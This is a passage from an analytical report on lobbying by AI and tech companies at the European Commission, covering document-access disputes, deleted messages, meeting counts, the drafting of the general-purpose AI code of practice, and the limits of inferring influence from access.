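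Some reports were also unclear about who attended. In *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators*, Singh (2025) wrote for Reuters that OpenAI took its concerns to Ribera, then specified that the meeting was with her office. Agence Europe checked the commissioner's list of meetings and reported in *OpenAI calls on European Commission to better regulate competition in AI sector* that only members of her cabinet attended. OpenAI told Reuters that it had made the same arguments in public.

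The quoted passages cover what OpenAI said but not what Ribera's advisers replied, and AppleInsider found no definitive conclusions in the minutes. Anyone who wants more detail still has to file a request. In 2026 Fanta asked for the emails and internal reports behind meetings that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and his cabinet had held with Meta, Amazon and Apple, even though the Commission had already published the minutes.

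The Commission also withholds some minutes. It refused to release a document from a Digital Markets Act investigation that contained minutes of meetings with Meta. According to the European Ombudsman, who received a complaint about the refusal, the Commission relied on a general presumption that releasing such documents would undermine an ongoing investigation. Companies and officials need some confidentiality during an investigation, but a general presumption lets the Commission refuse without showing what harm releasing a particular document would do.

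### The letters to Virkkunen

The Commission has also tried to withhold ordinary lobbying letters. The Irish Times asked for correspondence between Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, and executives at Meta, Google and Amazon. Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, refused on 6 May 2025, arguing that the letters contained the companies' views and that releasing them could "undermine their commercial interests". The newspaper appealed and received the letters a year after its first request, as it recounts in *The European Commission does not want you to read this article*.

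The quoted passages contain nothing that looks like a trade secret. Nick Clegg, then Meta's top lobbyist, complained that "regulatory delays" meant Europeans got AI technology much later than others. Google's Kent Walker mentioned an investment of more than €4.5 billion in a Finnish data centre and wanted to discuss the EU's digital laws. Amazon hoped to contribute to "competitiveness and AI development". These are political arguments, and Meta had little commercial reason to hide a complaint it wanted policymakers to act on.

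Another part of the Commission had already released very similar letters. In *Apple seeks ‘constructive and open dialogue’ with new EU competition chief* (2025), The Irish Times reported on tech companies' correspondence with Ribera and her staff, which it had obtained. In one letter, from December 2024, Microsoft wrote of its "deep roots" in Europe. Whether an applicant gets a letter seems to depend partly on which department holds it.

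The newspaper's account of the Virkkunen dispute links the refusal to von der Leyen's tighter control over information. She may have encouraged more caution, but Viola made the decision, and the newspaper does not report that her office was involved.

A Commission spokesman replied that the Commission upheld the highest standards of transparency and released documents in nearly 80% of about 700 requests a year. That total is probably wrong. Henning's October 2023 request was already numbered 2023/6046, so 700 may be closer to the monthly figure. The release rate is also a poor measure of quality, because a heavily redacted page may count as a release. In October 2026, PEN International's *European Union* (2026), an open letter to von der Leyen from media outlets and press freedom groups, complained of long delays and of redactions so heavy that the documents conveyed "no clear information".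 The groups asked her to revoke internal rules from December 2024 that they said made access harder.

Correspondence can reveal meetings that companies wanted but did not get. Google, TikTok, Meta and Amazon all sought meetings with McGrath when he took office in December 2024, and he sidestepped Meta's requests for him to meet Clegg and other executives, according to The Irish Times (2025). Before OpenAI met Vestager's cabinet on 31 May 2023, it had asked to meet Vestager herself, judging by the name of a file that Henning received. The register lists only meetings that took place, so it cannot show how often AI companies tried and failed to see von der Leyen.

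### Messages that nobody filed

Applicants can obtain only documents the Commission has kept. In 2019, EUobserver's *Missing* revealed that the Commission had no written records of what was said at several meetings between Jourová and technology companies. Jourová said there should have been minutes and that she did not know why there were none.

Text messages are even harder to obtain. According to the campaign group Access Info (2025), the Commission's internal rules require staff to register only documents with "important information which is not short-lived". The rule spares officials from archiving trivial messages, but it also lets them decide which of their own messages are important enough to register.

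Matina Stevi, a journalist at The New York Times, asked the Commission for the texts von der Leyen exchanged with Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, during the purchase of COVID-19 vaccines. The Commission replied that it did not hold them. On 14 May 2025 the General Court of the European Union annulled that decision. According to its *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025), courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says a document does not exist, but Stevi and her newspaper had overturned that presumption with "relevant and consistent evidence" of the exchanges. The Commission therefore had to explain credibly why it could not find the texts, including how it had searched and whether someone had deleted them.

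The Commission did not release the messages after the ruling. In a letter of 28 July 2025, it said that von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, had read them in summer 2021 and decided not to keep them because they only arranged phone calls. Fanta had already requested them in May 2021. According to heise's *Pfizergate*, von der Leyen's phone had since been replaced several times without a transfer of data. Nobody outside the Commission can now check whether Seibert judged the texts correctly.

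Fanta (2025) soon tested the ruling by requesting WhatsApp messages between Ribera and a Politico journalist, parts of which Politico had published. The competition department extended its deadline in a letter that still contained the template's instruction to "EXPLAIN BRIEFLY THE REASONS". It cited a very large number of documents, although Fanta had asked for a single conversation. The Commission then refused the request because the messages had disappeared in line with its IT security recommendations. Automatic deletion protects officials if someone steals or hacks their phones, but it can destroy a message before anyone knows to ask for it. Fanta appealed, arguing that the Pfizer ruling required the Commission to explain how and when these messages had disappeared.

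Stevi could win because there was independent evidence that the Pfizer texts had existed. No comparable evidence has surfaced of texts between von der Leyen and the head of an AI company. If someone requested such messages today and the Commission said it had none, the court would presume that this was true.

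## What watchdogs and journalists counted

Document requests usually cover only a few meetings, so watchdogs and journalists count the published entries to learn whom the Commission meets most often. The best-known count of AI meetings is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), published while Parliament, Council and Commission were still negotiating the AI Act. By its count, 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, as were 66% of those held by members of the European Parliament (MEPs).

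### The numbers behind the 86%

Of the 97 meetings behind the Commission figure, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. MEPs reported 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. The industry shares are about 87% and 67%, but Corporate Europe Observatory rounded both down in its press release.

The Parliament data stop on 12 October 2023, two months before the political deal. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a meeting as about AI if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language. It then sorted the lobbyists into groups such as industry, civil society and academia, and left the group blank for those it could not identify.

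Those blanks may explain part of the gap between the two institutions. In the Commission count, industry, civil society and academics account for all 97 meetings. In Parliament, about 60 of the 277 meetings were not counted as industry or civil society. If many of those were blanks, industry's real share was higher than 66%.

The count covers "senior Commission officials" as a group, with no separate figure for the President's office. Von der Leyen and her cabinet had three known contacts with large AI companies that year. Even if all three were among the 84 industry meetings, they would make up less than 4% of them, so the 86% figure mostly reflects meetings held by other commissioners and their staff.

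Commissioners' advisers attended more of the published meetings than commissioners did. When Transparency International EU split the meetings by rank in 2022, cabinet members had attended 10,437, commissioners 3,474 and directors-general 1,767.

Industry's share was high, but not unusually so for digital policy. Transparency International EU had found that companies and trade associations accounted for roughly 82% of high-level meetings on digital issues between November 2014 and November 2018, so the AI Act negotiations seem to have continued an old imbalance. The change was larger in Parliament, where industry's share of AI meetings had been 56% in 2019–2022.

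### The investigation of the GPAI code

The 2025 investigation of the GPAI code relied much less on counting. For its report *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory worked with its German partner LobbyControl to interview insiders and analyse confidential lobby papers. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code, and the report's figures mostly concern who took part.

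More than 1,000 parties expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission's AI Office approved nearly 400. It invited the companies that make AI models to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. Fifteen of the invited companies, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The other 350 or so participants had no access to those workshops. In the larger sessions they had to submit questions beforehand through an online tool and could not unmute themselves. Insiders said the AI Office never gave them the minutes of the company workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said that by then officials were saying only minor changes were possible.

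Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers in the process. The others did outnumber the developers by about ten to one, but the developers could speak directly to the people drafting the code, which probably mattered more.

Some unequal treatment is defensible, since these companies would have to apply the code. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) records both praise for the process as inclusive and complaints that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

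The investigation attributes two main changes in the third draft to the companies:

- **Discrimination.** Google and Microsoft wanted "large-scale, illegal discrimination" moved from the risks that developers must assess to a list of optional ones. They asked for this in identical wording, and the third draft did it.
- **Copyright.** Earlier drafts required "copyright due diligence" on datasets obtained from others. The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

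The identical wording is good evidence that Google and Microsoft coordinated, or at least copied from the same source. It is weaker evidence of why the draft changed, because the companies had sent these papers to national governments, while the chairs wrote the code. As with OpenAI's 2022 white paper, the evidence doesn't show that the requests reached the people who changed the text. The companies may have made the same requests in the workshops, but outsiders can't check without minutes.

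The investigation also came out in April 2025, before the code was final, so readers cannot tell from the third draft alone what the companies won in the end. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, had objected to that draft and met the AI Office about it. He told Fortune (2025) that there was still "space for improvement".

The Commission did not reply to the two groups before publication. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then told Euronews that "No one received any 'structural favouring'" and that all participants had the same opportunities "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). In his quoted remarks, Regnier did not deny that the company workshops took place, and it is hard to see how they were open to everyone on the same terms. Neither Kroet nor the two groups quote a reply from the chairs, Google or Microsoft.

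The groups also raised a concern about the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, helped companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments on the code. Wavestone would not discuss its tasks, citing customer privacy. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the Ombudsman in June. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

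Later that month, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the more serious allegation that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and shown the latest text only to them. The claim is worth taking seriously because Paul Nemitz had been a director at the Commission until that year, but the article is an opinion piece and gives no source for it.

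None of this concerns a meeting with von der Leyen. She appears in the investigation because of a speech in Paris in February 2025, in which she said she wanted a way of life "where AI is everywhere". The speech is evidence of the political mood, but it doesn't show that she intervened in the code.

### Totals for the whole Commission

The wider publication duty explains most of the rise from 2,183 to 5,813 meetings that Kergueno found at the start of the second term. The average number of meetings per official who had to publish them fell from roughly 5.5 to 3.9.

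The lower average does not mean lobbying declined, because a head of unit probably meets fewer lobbyists than a commissioner's adviser. A fair comparison would include only commissioners, cabinets and directors-general in both periods. When the rules stayed the same, the totals changed little. *100 days of Commission lobbying* (Kergueno, 2020) found just over 1,400 high-level meetings in von der Leyen's first 100 days, compared with 1,539 in Juncker's.

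Each group's share of meetings is less sensitive to the new rules. The news outlet Table.Media analysed the 2025 meetings of commissioners' cabinets, which had to publish their meetings even before the rules changed. The Good Lobby (2026) reports its finding that individual companies had 40% of the meetings, trade associations 29% and NGOs 16%. Transparency International EU also found a 16% share for NGOs in an analysis that covered many more officials, and Kergueno (2026) says in *Who really has the EU's ear* that this figure has stayed constant throughout the term.

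The decline in NGO access is less certain. The Good Lobby gives the NGO share in the first term as 22%. But Table.Media's *Commission* (2024) counted 15,692 meetings held by commissioners and cabinets in that term. Brussels Signal's *NGOs gained influence under von der Leyen while companies lost theirs* (2025), which summarises Table.Media's analysis, put the number with NGOs at 2,747. That is 17.5% of the total. Table.Media may have changed its categories between the two analyses, but if it didn't, the NGO share has barely moved.

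An average for all cabinets is also weak evidence about the President's. Businesses and professional associations accounted for 84% of the meetings held by the cabinet of Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for simplification. The Good Lobby's *EU Policy Engagement Index* (2025) found that Séjourné's cabinet held by far the most meetings, so it affects the overall share more than cabinets with fewer meetings do.

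The Dutch publication Emerce found that American companies made up 9% of companies but had 19% of the meetings with the Commission between 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the most frequent visitors. Kitson (2026) explains in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* that the result depends on how one assigns nationality. American companies averaged more than twice as many meetings as European ones, but only 1.6 times as many if one leaves out groups with a registered address in Europe, such as Google.

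The Financial Times counted 302 meetings that Google held with the Commission and Parliament since the 2024 election, more than any European company held. Twenty-two were about the Digital Omnibus. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the newspaper found errors in the records and checked part of the data by hand. The newspaper described its figures as estimates.

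| Count | Period | Whose meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 2023 | Senior Commission officials, on AI | 84 of 97 with industry |
| Corporate Europe Observatory | 2023, to 12 October | MEPs, on AI | 185 of 277 with industry |
| Kergueno | December 2024 to 8 April 2025 | All Commission officials who must publish | 5,813, counted once per organisation; 16% with civil society |
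| Table.Media, in The Good Lobby | 2025 | Commissioners' cabinets | 69% with business, 16% with NGOs |
| Emerce, in Kitson | 2025 to September 2026 | Commission | US companies: 9% of companies, 19% of meetings |
| Financial Times, in Andersen | Since June 2024 | Commission and Parliament | Google 302, Apple 257, Amazon 239 |

Of these, only Kergueno's gives a separate figure for von der Leyen, the three meetings of her own that she published.

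*By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), Transparency International EU's latest criticism of US lobbyists' access to EU politicians, examined changes to sustainability laws and the meetings of Dombrovskis and an MEP. It has little to do with AI or von der Leyen's office. The Commission disputes the criticism, the German broadcaster ntv reported (Verstl, 2026, *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*).

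In February 2025 the Commission held a closed round table and did not publish the meeting. Its list of participants included 110 organisations, at least two-thirds of them representing business. Transparency International EU got the list 17 months later, after an appeal. If the Commission held a similar event on AI, a count based on published entries would miss it.

### Meetings or organisations

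When some meetings are round tables, the result also depends on whether one counts meetings or the organisations attending them. Suppose an official holds four meetings in a month. In the first case, two are with one NGO each, one is with a single company and one is with seven companies together. In the second, three are with one company each and one is with a coalition of seven NGOs.

| Invented example | Industry's share of meetings | Industry's share of attendances |
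|---|---|---|
| Seven companies at one meeting | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Seven NGOs at one meeting | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Counting attendances shows how many organisations took part, while counting meetings comes closer to showing how an official spent their time. Both methods are valid, but a share of attendances, such as Integrity Watch's 16% for NGOs, should not be compared with a share of meetings.

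The problem affects the 86% figure less, because the rules in force in 2023 defined a meeting as bilateral. One trip to Brussels can still produce several entries. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* notes that Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, met three commissioners in one day. Google had ten AI meetings with commissioners and their cabinets in 2023, almost as many as all civil society groups together.

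Averages can also mislead. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said that Big Tech had more than one meeting a day with Commission officials, according to Kroet (2025), *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* gives the total as 146 between January and June, which is more than one a day only if weekends are excluded. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) gives a figure of three meetings a day from the same research, probably because that figure includes meetings with MEPs.

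### Duplicates, vague subjects and missing requests

Duplicate entries distort totals more than shares. If ten of the 84 industry meetings in the 2023 count were duplicates, industry would still have 74 of 87 meetings, or 85%. But if two of the meetings behind a claim such as "Google had ten meetings" were duplicates, the true total would be eight.

Vague subject lines are a bigger problem, because someone searching for AI will miss an entry that reads "digital topics". The missing meetings could be with companies or with NGOs, so the count could overstate or understate industry's share. But the omissions would have to be very lopsided to overturn the result. Bringing industry's share down to two-thirds would take 29 overlooked AI meetings with NGOs or academics, more than twice the 13 counted, and none with companies.

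The most important missing number is how many organisations asked for a meeting. If 90 companies and 10 NGOs ask, and an official accepts half of each, industry gets 90% of the meetings even though the official treated both groups alike. The Commission does not publish the requests it turns down. Released letters show that some companies also failed to get meetings, but there are far too few letters to calculate an acceptance rate.

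The Transparency Register provides a rough baseline. Companies and business associations make up 47% of registered organisations and NGOs 27%, according to Kergueno's 2026 analysis. Business's share of meetings is therefore larger than its share of registered organisations. But the register counts Google and a two-person NGO as one organisation each, and most registered organisations have no particular interest in AI.

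High demand for meetings from companies would explain the imbalance but not fully excuse it. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials should consult broadly so that particular interests do not skew their conclusions, and an official who only accepts invitations will mostly hear from organizations with the staff to send them.

### From access to influence

Kergueno cautions that "access does not equal legislative impact". Corporate Europe Observatory is less careful. After France, Germany and Italy blocked rules for foundation models in late 2023, its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* called this "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying" and cited the 86% in support. But the 86% covers meetings with the Commission, not with the national governments that blocked the rules.

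To show that a company influenced a law, one has to establish that it asked for a change and that the text changed because of the request. Corporate Europe Observatory offers evidence beyond the number of meetings. MEPs reported 67 AI meetings in March 2023, the busiest month, when Parliament's negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later dropped that idea and adopted lighter duties. Lobbying could explain the change, but the proposal itself probably attracted the lobbyists, and some conservative MEPs had disliked it from the start.

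In an October 2023 paper, Microsoft argued that the AI Act should cover only "the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Microsoft very likely knew about the closed talks, but the paper does not identify its source, who could have been in Parliament, a national government or the Commission.

The companies also lost some arguments, which suggests that access does not reliably produce influence. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, but the final Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk". Google and Microsoft wanted to remove the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content.

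Other pressures pushed in the same direction as the companies. France wanted to protect Mistral, and Germany had its own AI developer, Aleph Alpha. Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes how the Commission's drive to cut red tape put the GPAI code in a difficult political position. The American government suggested edits to the AI Act in 2023 and sent a letter opposing the code in 2025. Companies could also threaten not to sign the code, as Meta did in February 2025, and they didn't need a meeting to do so. Regulators rely on the companies' technical knowledge, as CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* discusses, and would therefore meet them often even without favouritism.

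These explanations do not entirely rule out lobbying. Mistral's adviser Cédric O was a former French minister, so the company may have influenced France's position. But that influence would have gone through the French government and would not appear in the Commission's meeting records.

The two watchdogs used the same method for the Digital Omnibus, matching the industry's messages to the Commission's proposed changes. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* reproduces part of that analysis. A close match is better evidence of influence than a meeting count, but it can mislead if researchers look only for requests that succeeded.

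Companies rarely admit directly that their lobbying changed a law. Kergueno and colleagues quote ExxonMobil's claim that the EU had "modified" a sustainability law "because of our advocacy". A company may exaggerate its own success, but such a statement is at least about why the law changed. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes nothing comparable from an AI company.

It published a 134-page document that Meta sent governments during the AI Act negotiations. The document set Meta's preferred wording beside the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's, with changes to dozens of provisions. Comparing every request with the final law would be a better test, because it would show how often Meta failed as well as how often it succeeded.
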